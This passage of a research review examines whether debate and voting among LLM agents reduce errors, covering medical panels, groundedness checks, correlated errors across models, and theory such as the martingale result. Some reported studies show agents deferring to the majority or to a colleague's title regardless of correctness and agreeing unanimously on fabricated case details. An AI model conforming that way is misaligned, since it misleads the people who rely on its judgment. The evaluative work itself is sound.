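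| GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 2.1% |

One strong model was enough, whether it wrote the proposals or the final answer. The small model did well when given good proposals, presumably by copying them. GPT-5.4-mini did well even with bad proposals, but it also had the question and the notes, so it could have ignored the proposals and answered on its own. Its rate of refuted claims was 4.4%, almost the same as the 4.2% when it worked alone.

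The result resembles the test missing from the contract experiment, in which a different model would do the checking. Here, a different model removed errors about a patient's notes that a copy of the first model had left in. But the different model was also much better, and a better model would make fewer such errors whether or not it shared the first one's priors. A mixed system that beat both of its members would be evidence for shared priors, but these mixtures roughly matched the stronger member.

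MIMIC-DI was a partial exception, because poor proposals harmed the final output more there. When DeepSeek-V4.1-flash aggregated proposals from Llama-3.2-3B, 23.1% of claims contradicted the source, compared with 11.2% when the proposals came from GPT-5.4-mini.

### Showing models their own errors

In all three systems, a model revises text written by copies of itself. Jang and colleagues suspected that collaboration helps only models that are good at revising, so they tested this ability separately. Whenever a single agent's explanation contained errors, they asked the same model the same question again and listed the statements to avoid. For a factual contradiction, they also gave the model the passage that refuted the statement.

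| Model | Factual contradiction | Fabrication | Contextual inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −53% | −33% | −22% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | −31% | −16% | −27% |
| Qwen3-32B | −19% | no change | −4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10% | +8% | +6% |

The changes for Llama-3.2-3B, and the small change in Qwen3-32B's contextual inconsistency, could be due to chance. Llama-3.2-3B could remove a contradiction between two of its own statements when the researchers pointed it out, but it introduced new contradictions at about twice the rate of the other models.

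The four models rank in the same order here as by the average effect of collaboration. With four models, the two orders would match by chance one time in 24. The two measures also agree less closely than their rankings do, since DeepSeek-V4.1-flash used corrections well but gained nothing on average from collaboration.

Some of the improvement may come from rerunning only the items that had errors the first time, rather than from the feedback. Because errors vary between attempts, those items would tend to look better on a second attempt even without a list of mistakes. This effect should be larger for strong models, because more of their items are error-free and never rerun, so it could contribute to the ranking. The paper doesn't describe a control run without the feedback.

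Even so, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash corrected roughly a quarter of their contextual inconsistencies, or misstatements about patient records, once they knew which ones were wrong. Copies of these models working together had left such errors almost unchanged. This suggests that collaboration fails here more because the two models don't find their misreadings than because they can't correct them.

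### What agents do when they discuss a case

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran six published medical systems on exam questions, research abstracts and medical images, 14,400 cases in all. Every agent in a system used the same model. Gemini 3 Flash then audited each discussion between the agents for ten kinds of failure that the researchers and clinicians had identified in earlier transcripts.

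| Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|
| An agent repeats earlier views without re-examining the evidence | 98.4% |
| An agent in a specialist role gives only generic reasoning | 42.7% |
| The final decision follows an agent's title or style, not the evidence | 28.8% |
| The system assigns the wrong specialty to the case | 22.7% |
| The system reverses itself between rounds without new information | 18.5% |
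| An agent misstates the facts of the case | 16.6% |
| Agents leave a direct conflict unresolved | 9.3% |
| The final decision overlooks incompatible reasons for the same answer | 5.5% |
| A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.1% |
| An agent ignores the image or misses the question about it | 4.6% |

The audit groups nonexistent lesions, overlooked visible abnormalities and misidentified structures under misstated facts, whereas the contract study separated these kinds of error. The audit therefore can't show whether discussion removes one kind more often than another, but one case shows how such an error can spread. An agent chose the right answer about a pathology image but described the specimen's label as a surgical clamp. Later agents built on the imagined surgical scene and agreed unanimously on a wrong answer.

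Agreement can also hide a disagreement about the facts. In another case, three specialists chose the same option but used incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The agent that combined their views treated the conflict as a difference in terminology.

The 98.4% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts every case in which any agent repeats itself at any step, and repeating a correct view does no harm. Some failures became more common in later rounds, such as deference to an agent's title, which rose from 35% of first syntheses to 69% of third ones. However, several of the systems stop when the agents agree, so only contested cases reach a third round in those systems. The rise may therefore reflect harder cases rather than more discussion.

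The rates are also approximate. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the auditor's decisions rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had reported and found six failures among the 200 steps it had passed.

The six systems did no better than one agent on final answers. Across 144 comparisons with a single copy of the same model, their published scores were higher in 57, equal in 17 and lower in 70. Most comparisons used only 100 questions, so many of the differences are noise. ReConcile, the system closest to peer debate, scored higher in 10 comparisons, the same in 2 and lower in 12.

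### Agreement after discussion

Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, measured false consensus more directly by recording how each agent voted before and after an exchange. Three agents answered a medical exam question separately, read a short report that combined their analyses, and voted again. With Qwen3-32B on US licensing questions, the results were:

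| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents agree | 81.2% | 96.8% |
| Accuracy when they agree | 89.9% | 84.5% |
| All three agree on a wrong answer | 8.2% | 15.0% |

The final answers were right 83.3% of the time, slightly less often than the majority answers before the exchange (84.1%). Unanimous errors also rose with the other two models and on a set of Vietnamese questions.

This happened because agents gave way to the majority almost regardless of who was right. When one Qwen3-32B agent disagreed with the other two, it switched to their answer 76% of the time if its own answer was wrong and 72% of the time if its own answer was right. Du and colleagues explain that debate works because copies of a model disagree about doubtful facts and then drop them. Disagreement was a useful warning here too, but the agents came to agree without establishing which answer was right. Among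 answers that were unanimous at the end, 90% were right if the agents had agreed from the start, and 59% if they had begun with a two-to-one split.

When exactly one of Nguyen and colleagues' agents began with the right answer, the final answer was wrong 65% to 78% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. Zhu and colleagues found that a wrong majority overrode a correct minority in only 5.1% of cases. The two results don't conflict, because most cases have no correct minority to override.

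A hospital deciding which answers a doctor should check would thus do better to use the votes from before the discussion. Nguyen and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they let agents read each other's full analyses and, in a separate test, when they used three different models.

### A medical system without debate

One medical system reduced both hallucinations and omissions, but its agents never challenged each other. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which was built for choosing stroke treatments. One agent summarises the patient's case, a second follows four diagnostic steps that doctors derived from clinical guidelines, and a third restricts the answer to four options. Averaged over six models, the share of cases with at least one hallucination fell from 33.6% to 20.6%,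 and the share with at least one omission fell from 38.5% to 24.5%.

Several features of the design could explain this. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the summaries for every model, so the weaker models had help from a stronger one. The single models answered in free text, which may have given them more chances to make errors. Yan and colleagues also tested the components separately, but measured only accuracy. For treatment decisions, the guideline steps added 6.3 percentage points over asking for an answer directly, and the summary added 0.6. If hallucinations followed the same pattern, most of the benefit came from the guideline steps, which a single agent could also follow.

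## Can a panel of identical models tell whether a source supports a claim?

In the medical exam experiment, agents often had nothing to check a claim against. A groundedness check removes that problem by giving every agent both the claim and the evidence for it. The agents only have to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, without recalling or finding anything, so most mistakes must come from misreading the evidence or from requiring too much or too little support.

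Ji had a panel of three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, an OpenAI model, judge whether sources supported claims. The panel beat a single agent on some datasets and lost to it on others. Ji concludes that the discussion mostly made the panel stricter or more lenient, rather than better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. But the single agent ran on a different model, so the experiment doesn't show what debate itself contributed.

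### How the panel decides

The skeptic looks for contradictions and for parts of the claim that the evidence doesn't cover. The advocate accepts paraphrases and direct inferences. The domain expert checks that the evidence covers the names, quantities and relationships in the claim. Each agent gives a verdict and a confidence score before and after the agents exchange arguments.

The panel follows a fixed rule and adopts a verdict of "supported" or "unsupported" if at least two agents give it. If no two agree and the skeptic has rejected the claim, the panel rejects it. Otherwise it abstains, which counts as an error.

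The test used 1,950 examples from six datasets. Half the claims in each dataset are supported, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. Ji ran every example six times, once for each order in which the three agents could speak.

| Dataset | What the panel checks | Single GPT-5 mini | Panel | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | Wikipedia claims, where a small edit can change the answer | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 (+4.5 to +12.4) |
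| Composed | Four WiCE claims joined into one, all of which must be supported | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 (+0.8 to +3.5) |
| RAGTruth | Text that a model wrote from retrieved documents | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 (−0.2 to +4.2) |
| HaluEval | Answers to questions, some of them hallucinated | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 (−1.9 to +2.9) |
| WiCE | Wikipedia claims with detailed evidence | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
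| SciFact | Scientific claims with abstracts of papers | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 (−6.9 to −2.0) |

The panel did better on VitaminC and Composed and worse on SciFact, and the other three results are inconclusive. The gain on Composed means little, because a panel that rejected every claim would score about the same 50.5%. This panel nearly did that, accepting only 3.8% of the supported claims. On WiCE it accepted 79.5% of supported claims. If its errors on the parts of a joined claim were independent, at that rate it would have accepted all four parts about 40% of the time. Either the panel was much stricter with long claims, or something went wrong when Ji joined the claims.

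### What a fair comparison would need

Ji calls the difference in models the study's largest limitation. When the single agent was a reasoning model, the panel's gain of 8.5 points on VitaminC became a loss of 1.3, and its gain of 2.0 on RAGTruth became a loss of 2.3. The 1.3-point loss is inconsistent with the panel's VitaminC score in the table, which is 5.6 points below the 90.9% that the reasoning model scored alone. Ji may have rerun the panel for this comparison, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

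The panel's first round could have provided a fairer comparison without extra runs, since each copy of GPT-5.5 Chat judges the claim alone before it reads anything from the others. Ji doesn't report how accurate those verdicts were. The nearest substitute is a side test on WiCE, in which the panel scored 83.6% when agents could read the earlier discussion and 78.8% when they could not. This is some evidence that the exchange helped, but Ji gives no confidence interval for the difference, and changing only the speaking order moved the panel's WiCE score by up to four points.

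*Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) compared debate with a single copy of the same model. The agents answered 100 yes/no questions about clauses in CUAD contracts, all using the same five retrieved passages. In the debates, three agents spoke in turn until either a majority or all three agreed, for at most five rounds.

| Model | One agent | Debate until a majority agrees | Debate until all agree |
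|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 83.4% | 80.6% | 80.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 72.8% | 71.0% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3.1 | 68.8% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| Phi-4 | 64.8% | 64.4% | 64.6% |

Debate scored lower in every case, though some of the gaps are tiny. A limit of five sentences per turn left the debaters less room to reason, which may explain part of the loss. A yes/no answer also doesn't show how an agent read the clause. Still, this is the closest available control for Ji's experiment, and it provides no evidence that debate helps copies of a model read contracts better.

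Copies of a model can help each other on other tasks. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) had three copies of a model answer multiple-choice questions without documents. In 6,925 debates, discussion corrected about 800 wrong majorities and overturned about 250 right ones. Those agents had to recall facts and work out answers, so they may have had more to offer each other than agents that had all read the same passage.

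### Better discrimination or a moved threshold

Discussion can improve a panel's verdicts by helping the agents distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones. For example, the skeptic might point out the words "except as provided in Section 4.2" to agents that had missed them. But discussion can also change how much support the agents require. A stricter panel rejects more claims that misread a clause, but it also rejects more claims that are accurate.

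Signal detection theory measures these effects separately. As Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, explain it, sensitivity is how far apart sound and flawed work look to a judge, and the criterion is where the judge draws the line. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, use the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

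c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For groundedness, H is the share of unsupported claims that the judge rejects, and F is the share of supported claims that it rejects. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means the judge is better able to tell unsupported claims from supported ones, and a lower c means the judge is stricter.

Ji reports the share of supported claims that each system accepted. Because the datasets are balanced, the share of unsupported claims that each system rejected can be calculated from that figure and the system's accuracy. The table below shows the results of applying the formulas to these shares. The value before each arrow is for a single GPT-5 mini, and the value after it is for the panel. Abstentions on supported claims are counted as rejections. Composed is left out because its shares are too extreme for useful estimates.

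| Dataset | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 58.4% → 76.4% | 95.2% → 94.1% | 1.88 → 2.28 | −0.73 → −0.42 |
| RAGTruth | 83.7% → 76.9% | 43.9% → 54.6% | 0.83 → 0.85 | 0.57 → 0.31 |
| HaluEval | 84.1% → 86.5% | 80.7% → 79.4% | 1.87 → 1.92 | 0.07 → 0.14 |
| WiCE | 87.5% → 79.5% | 78.1% → 82.2% | 1.93 → 1.75 | 0.19 → −0.05 |
| SciFact | 70.0% → 62.9% | 92.6% → 90.9% | 1.97 → 1.66 | −0.46 → −0.50 |

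The panel's results on RAGTruth fit Ji's explanation almost exactly. The panel caught more unsupported text because it rejected more text overall, including supported text, and its ability to tell supported from unsupported text barely changed.

A moved threshold explains the VitaminC results less well, although Ji cites them as another example of one. If GPT-5 mini's threshold had only been lowered until it accepted 76.4% of the supported claims, the share of unsupported claims it rejected should have dropped from 95.2% to about 88%. The panel's share was only about one point below 95.2%, so the panel was better at telling these claims apart, perhaps only because GPT-5.5 Chat reads more accurately than GPT-5 mini. The SciFact results don't look like a moved threshold either, since the panel did worse on both supported and unsupported claims.

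The effect of speaking order is better evidence for Ji's view, because the model stays the same. Panels tended to reject more claims when the skeptic spoke first and accept more when the advocate did. On SciFact, accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending on the order, and the best order was about as accurate as the single agent.

Studies without debate also find that context can shift a model's threshold even when the evidence stays the same. Chen and colleagues had five models check restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and always showed them the review that exposed any error. They then added increasingly detailed accounts of how another model had supposedly checked the recommendation. The five models still caught almost every error, but the share of correct recommendations rejected by the most susceptible one rose from 58% to 96%. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that changing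 the standing instructions of 13 models affected their willingness to refuse requests much more than their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

Longer debates may move the threshold further. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), agents debated whether search results were relevant. A second round corrected some mistakes, but further rounds pushed the remaining ambiguous cases towards a wrong verdict of "irrelevant".

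### What the second round added

If debate works by drawing attention to overlooked details, second-round arguments should contain something new. Ji measured how far they differed from the first round using embeddings, which represent texts as points so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Across about 61,000 observations, the median distance between a second-round argument and the first-round content was 0.068, where zero means no difference. Only one argument in 20 had a distance above 0.347. Most evidently repeated or rephrased what the agents had already written.

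This measure could easily miss the details that matter most for misreading. A sentence about an indemnity probably lies very close to the same sentence with "except as provided in Section 4.2" added, so a decisive correction could score as almost nothing new. Ji accepts that individual arguments may still have been useful. However, in a sample of 3,000 arguments, those with more new material were slightly more likely to be wrong (a correlation of −0.21), perhaps because agents wrote more new material about hard claims.

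The agents' confidence was also a poor guide to whether their verdicts were right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong verdict, the right one had the higher confidence score 53.5% of the time after the first round and 60.6% after the second, compared with 50% for guessing. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right only about 58% of the time, less often than those between 0.6 and 0.7 (62.9%). Giving more weight to confident agents would therefore do little to improve the panel.

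### Errors that no prompt fixed

The role prompts might have been badly written, so Ji used an automatic search to improve them. A model studied the panel's mistakes and proposed new prompts for one role at a time, and the search kept those that helped on practice examples. The rule for combining verdicts stayed the same. Ji then compared seven alternative sets of prompts with the original on 120 new examples, 20 from each dataset.

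The original prompts scored 53.3% and the best alternative 59.2%. The best alternative instructed the skeptic to accept valid paraphrases and inferences, and to reject unsupported claims instead of abstaining. It corrected seven verdicts and made no correct verdict wrong. The original panel had abstained in all seven cases, so the gain is useful but comes from abstaining less often. It could also be luck, since the p-value is about 0.11 after correction for testing seven alternatives, although a second set of 120 examples showed a similar gain of 5.0 points.

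The panel got the other 49 examples wrong under every set of prompts. The best set got right every example that any set got right, so a vote among the sets could not have beaten it. In 40 of the 49, the panel judged a supported claim to be unsupported. The risk in the supply contract was the opposite error, that a second reader would accept a summary that had dropped an exception.

The 49 failures are probably not typical of the panel, which averaged about 74% across the same datasets in the main experiment. Ji doesn't explain the 20-point difference, which is too large to put down to chance.

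Some of the persistent errors may also be faults in the datasets. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets, including WiCE, RAGTruth and SciFact, and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. But most of the corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported", and wrong labels of that kind would not account for Ji's 40 rejected claims.

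Single agents can be too strict as well, even when they have the right evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) examined 34 claims that a fact-checking system had wrongly marked as lacking enough information. For 33 of them, the model had received all the evidence that the human annotators relied on. It abstained on 15 of these and reached a definite verdict on the other 18, but automatic checks then replaced those verdicts with abstentions. In one case, the model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that a claim about Labor Day was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The checks detected the mismatch and discarded the answer instead of correcting it.

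### How the majority overrules the skeptic

The rule for combining verdicts matters in Ji's panel too, because the three roles don't all make the same mistakes. Ji measured the overlap in their errors with the φ coefficient, which is 1 when two roles are wrong on exactly the same claims and 0 when their errors are unrelated.

| Dataset | Skeptic and advocate | Skeptic and domain expert | Advocate and domain expert |
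|---|---|---|---|
| Composed | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| HaluEval | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| RAGTruth | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| VitaminC | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| SciFact | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| WiCE | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.93 |

On WiCE and SciFact, the advocate and the domain expert made nearly the same errors, while the skeptic often made different ones. But this difference could seldom affect the result. If the advocate and the domain expert both accept a summary that drops an exception, the panel accepts it by majority, whatever the skeptic found. The skeptic's veto can matter only when at least one of the other two abstains.

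High correlations don't always mean that the agents misread the evidence in the same way. On Composed, all three rejected almost everything, so they were bound to be wrong on the same supported claims. Ji also doesn't specify whether the correlations come from verdicts before or after the exchange. If after, some of the overlap may come from agents deferring to each other, as Nguyen and colleagues saw in medical panels. Agents can differ more even when they share a document. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) detected more errors in summaries by assigning the agents opposing positions.

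It is unclear whether a more powerful skeptic would help, because Ji doesn't report how often the skeptic was right when the others overruled it. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) counted such cases for three different models on general question sets. The models split two to one on 686 of 1,754 questions, and the lone dissenter was right in 175 of those splits (25.5%). That is often enough to make a dissent worth checking, but always siding with the dissenter would have lowered accuracy.

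Whether a veto would help Ji's panel would also depend on the dataset, because a veto can only add rejections. It might help on RAGTruth, where the panel failed to reject about 45% of the unsupported text. It would probably make the main problem worse on SciFact, where the panel already failed to accept 37% of the supported claims.

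## Why do errors survive when debaters share training?

Yadav and Gurugubelli blamed shared priors for the misread clauses that survived their debate, and the roles in Ji's panel often made the same mistakes. A group of agents can outvote a mistake only if most of them don't make it, so the group's accuracy depends on how often each agent is wrong and whether they are wrong on the same items.

### Scattered and shared errors

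Suppose three agents check whether a clause contains an exception, and each is wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Exactly two are wrong 18.9% of the time (3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, because any of the three could be the one that is right). The majority is therefore wrong 21.6% of the time, compared with 30% for a single agent.

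Now suppose the clause invites a common misconception, so that each agent is wrong 80% of the time. The same calculation shows that the majority is wrong 51.2% + 38.4% = 89.6% of the time, so voting makes the error more common. Voting reduces error when each agent is wrong less than 50% of the time and increases it above 50%, and larger groups strengthen both effects. With seven agents, the majority is wrong 12.6% of the time in the first case and 96.7% in the second.

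A real contract would contain both kinds of clause. In the invented example below, a misconception affects 20 of 100 clauses, and each agent is wrong about 80% of those and 17.5% of the rest.

| | Expected errors, one agent | Expected errors, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 clauses with a shared misconception | 16.0 | 17.9 |
| 80 other clauses | 14.0 | 6.5 |
| Total | 30.0 | 24.4 |

The vote removes more than half of the scattered errors and adds a few shared ones. Misconceptions cause about half of the errors before the vote and almost three quarters afterwards.

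This arithmetic applies when all the agents who are wrong give the same wrong answer, as they must on a yes/no question. When there are several possible wrong answers, those agents may split their votes among them, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes. A shared misconception removes that protection too, because it leads the agents to the same wrong answer.

### How many independent votes a panel has

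The agents in this example never communicate, yet their errors are correlated, because the same clauses mislead all of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such correlation costs with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of agents and r is the average correlation between the errors of each pair, measured by the φ coefficient that Ji used. Agents with correlated errors tend to be right or wrong on the same items, so the number of right votes varies more from item to item. The formula gives the number of independent voters whose average vote would vary by the same amount.

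The table shows three agents that are each wrong 30% of the time.

| r | Effective votes | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 21.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 28.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 30.0% |

Pairwise correlation alone doesn't determine how often a majority is right, so the last column also assumes that the chance of a right answer varies smoothly between items. This assumption comes from a model in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading advice from language models. In the example with 100 clauses, r is about 0.3 and the majority is wrong 24.4% of the time. The smooth model gives an error rate of 26.8% for the same r.

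Adding agents helps less and less, because the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/r. At r = 0.5, a hundred agents provide slightly fewer effective votes than two independent agents. When the correlations Ji reported are averaged within each dataset, the three-role panel has between 1.07 effective votes (on the joined claims) and 1.44 (on WiCE).

### What happens when copies read each other

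*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) presents a theory of what happens when models exchange answers, which they don't do in a vote. The theory treats each answer as expressing a "latent concept", the underlying idea that a model infers from a text. For an indemnity clause, one concept might be an ordinary promise to cover third-party claims, and another might be the same promise with an exception.

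The main assumption is that the question and the other agents' answers affect what a model writes only by changing which concept it infers. After reading n answers, an agent then gives each concept a weight proportional to:

P(concept) × P(question | concept) × P(answer 1 | concept) × … × P(answer n | concept)

The first two terms represent what the agent would conclude alone, and the rest represent the pull of the answers it has read.

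Suppose a model's training makes an indemnity without an exception ten times as likely as one with an exception, and the words "except as provided in Section 4.2" favour the exception by only five to one. An agent working alone then favours the reading without the exception by two to one. Suppose also that a summary is three times as likely to omit the exception if that reading is correct. After three such summaries, the agent's odds for that reading rise to 54 to one (2 × 3 × 3 × 3). The agent has counted each summary as new evidence, although the three copies read the same clause with the same bias from training.

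A single answer that quoted the exception could reverse this, because an agent that expects the ordinary reading would hardly ever write one. For the same reason, copies that share this expectation are unlikely to produce such an answer.

Estornell and Liu proved three results from this model:

- When all the agents are copies of one model, the chance that a round changes the most likely concept approaches zero as the number of copies grows.
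- When many answers point to one concept, that concept comes to determine the next answer, and it drowns out both the minority's answers and the question.
- The more agents share a misconception, the lower the expected accuracy at the end of the debate. A model has a misconception if a wrong concept seems to it to explain more than half of the questions that really come from the right one.

The first two results describe very large groups, but most debates have about three agents. The third compares groups with more and fewer misled members, so it doesn't show that debate does worse than a vote. Estornell and Liu also suggest that models acquire the same misconceptions from similar training data, but they assume this in their theory and did not test it.

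Their experiments partly fit the theory. When the researchers controlled how many of 11 answers agreed, models became more likely to repeat the majority's answer as the majority grew. In ordinary debates between six copies of GPT-3.5, accuracy rose from 53% to 88% on arithmetic, but only from 61% to 63% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common human falsehoods. This would be expected if the copies make different arithmetic mistakes but hold the same false beliefs. Llama-2, however, gained more on TruthfulQA (five points) than on arithmetic (two points).

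### The martingale result

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that, under certain conditions, debate does not change an agent's expected accuracy. In their model, an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random. It then reads every agent's answer, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each.

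Suppose three copies each start with seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one, a belief of 70%. On average, 2.1 of the three answers will be right, so the expected share of right balls after the first round is (7 + 2.1) / (10 + 3), which is again 70%. If all three answers happen to be right, the belief rises to 77%, and if all three are wrong it falls to 54%. These changes cancel out on average:

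expected belief after the next round = current belief

A sequence with this property is a martingale, like a gambler's money in a series of fair bets.

The theorem concerns each agent's belief, so a vote among the agents can still help. In this example, all of the improvement comes from the vote. A vote before any exchange is right 78.4% of the time, but a vote after one round of debate is right about 78.0% of the time, because the agents have now all seen the same lucky or unlucky set of answers.

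Choi and colleagues also proved that a large vote almost always picks the right answer, but only if that answer is the most likely one to begin with. By the same reasoning, a large vote almost always picks a misconception if that is the most likely answer. Debate doesn't prevent this because it leaves the average belief unchanged.

#### What the theorem assumes

The mathematical model doesn't account for the quality of arguments, since a careful proof and a bare guess each add one ball. The theorem also requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical copies that all read each other meet this condition, but different models, or copies that read only some of the others, may not.

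If right answers persuade more than wrong ones do, beliefs drift towards the truth. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this by using the answer key to lock in every right answer as soon as an agent gave it. After five rounds, accuracy on a formal logic test was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% in ordinary debate. Real systems have no answer key, but other signals could replace it. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that beliefs also drift towards the truth if agents report confidence scores that track whether they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) derives a similar drift for models trained to criticise answers accurately.

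Sharing a misconception also makes it less likely that any agent starts with the right answer. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "recoverable headroom" for cases where the majority is wrong but at least one agent is right. In the earlier arithmetic, all three agents are wrong 2.7% of the time when errors are scattered, but 51.2% of the time when they share the misconception. When all three are wrong, debate can succeed only if the discussion produces an answer that none of them started with.

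#### Does real debate behave this way?

Choi and colleagues describe average accuracy as essentially flat over five rounds of debate. For Qwen2.5-7B, it moved by about a point or less on four of seven tests but fell by between four and nine points on the other three. The figures also seem to start after the first exchange, because a single copy of the model scored 81.4% on arithmetic, whereas the debaters averaged 54.0% in the first round listed. Debate apparently lowered accuracy on some of these tasks.

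Other models have done better than the theorem predicts. Zhao and colleagues found no gain over voting with Qwen2.5-3B but a lasting gain with Qwen3-4B. In debates that Li and colleagues ran, corrections outnumbered reversals of right majorities, and accuracy rose by about eight percentage points. Some of those corrections may have resolved ties, which the scoring broke alphabetically, and a change in the majority's accuracy doesn't strictly contradict a theorem about individual beliefs. But so large a gain is hard to explain if arguments have no effect.

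Small choices in scoring can change whether debate or voting scores higher. Du and colleagues found that debate scored higher than voting on grade-school mathematics. Choi and colleagues found the same, by 75.3% to 67.0%, when they extracted answers using Du and colleagues' method. When they told agents to write their final answers in a fixed format, voting scored higher, by 94.0% to 88.7%.

Across all seven tests, a vote among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9%, and the best form of debate averaged 73.8%. The gap comes entirely from the arithmetic test. Without it, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the vote stays about two points ahead even without the arithmetic test.

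### Do different models make different mistakes?

Errors may be correlated even between models from different companies, not just between copies of one model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the published answers of hundreds of models. Among 71 models on one leaderboard of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

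Models from the same company made the same errors slightly more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and, where they knew them, shared architectures. Better models may therefore be harder to combine usefully. Some of this agreement may have other causes. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and when the answer key is wrong, models that all answer correctly will seem to share an error.

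Kohli's test is closer to misreading. A panel of nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have scored about 94%. All nine models gave the same wrong answer on 29 of 1,000 items.

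Pairs of models from the same family were barely more correlated (about 0.44) than pairs from different families (0.39), and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60). Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. People disagreed to a moderate or high degree on two thirds of the items, so the right answer was sometimes debatable. But even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models' votes were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

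Results from forecasting and trading are similar or worse:

- In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama decided how prediction markets should settle. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, or about 1.4 effective votes. The majority was right 82.9% of the time, compared with about 91% for independent models.
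- In *Unanimously Bullish*, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made trading calls with a correlation of 0.96, so the three were worth 1.03 votes.

These figures overlap with the 1.07 to 1.44 votes of Ji's panel, which used one model throughout. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but using models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) report more optimistic evidence in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* They paired different models to find mistakes in other models' answers. An ideal judge that always sided with the right member of a pair would have removed between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors. However, this is weak evidence that the models err independently, because the questions had only two possible answers, and even a partner that guessed at random would let such a judge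 remove about half of the errors.

### Debate at equal computing cost

Three agents debating for several rounds generate far more text than one agent answering once, and a single agent might also improve if it reasoned for longer. Researchers raised this objection early. According to Choi and colleagues, Smit and colleagues reported in 2024 that debate did no better than advanced ways of prompting a single agent, and that its results depended heavily on settings.

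In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and debates the same limit on thinking tokens, the units of text a model uses to reason before its final answer. In the debates, two agents answered, criticised each other and passed the result to an aggregator. The questions required several linked facts. The table averages results across four models and two question sets.

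| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

Debate won only at the lowest token limit, where the models could do almost no reasoning, and the gap at the highest limits was very small. Debate was the most consistently strong of the five multi-agent designs, and it sometimes beat the single agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions, debate scored 47.0% at a limit of 5,000 tokens and the single agent scored 41.9%. Part of that lead probably arose because the single agent left tokens unused, since it reached 45.5% when the prompt encouraged it to analyse the question for longer.

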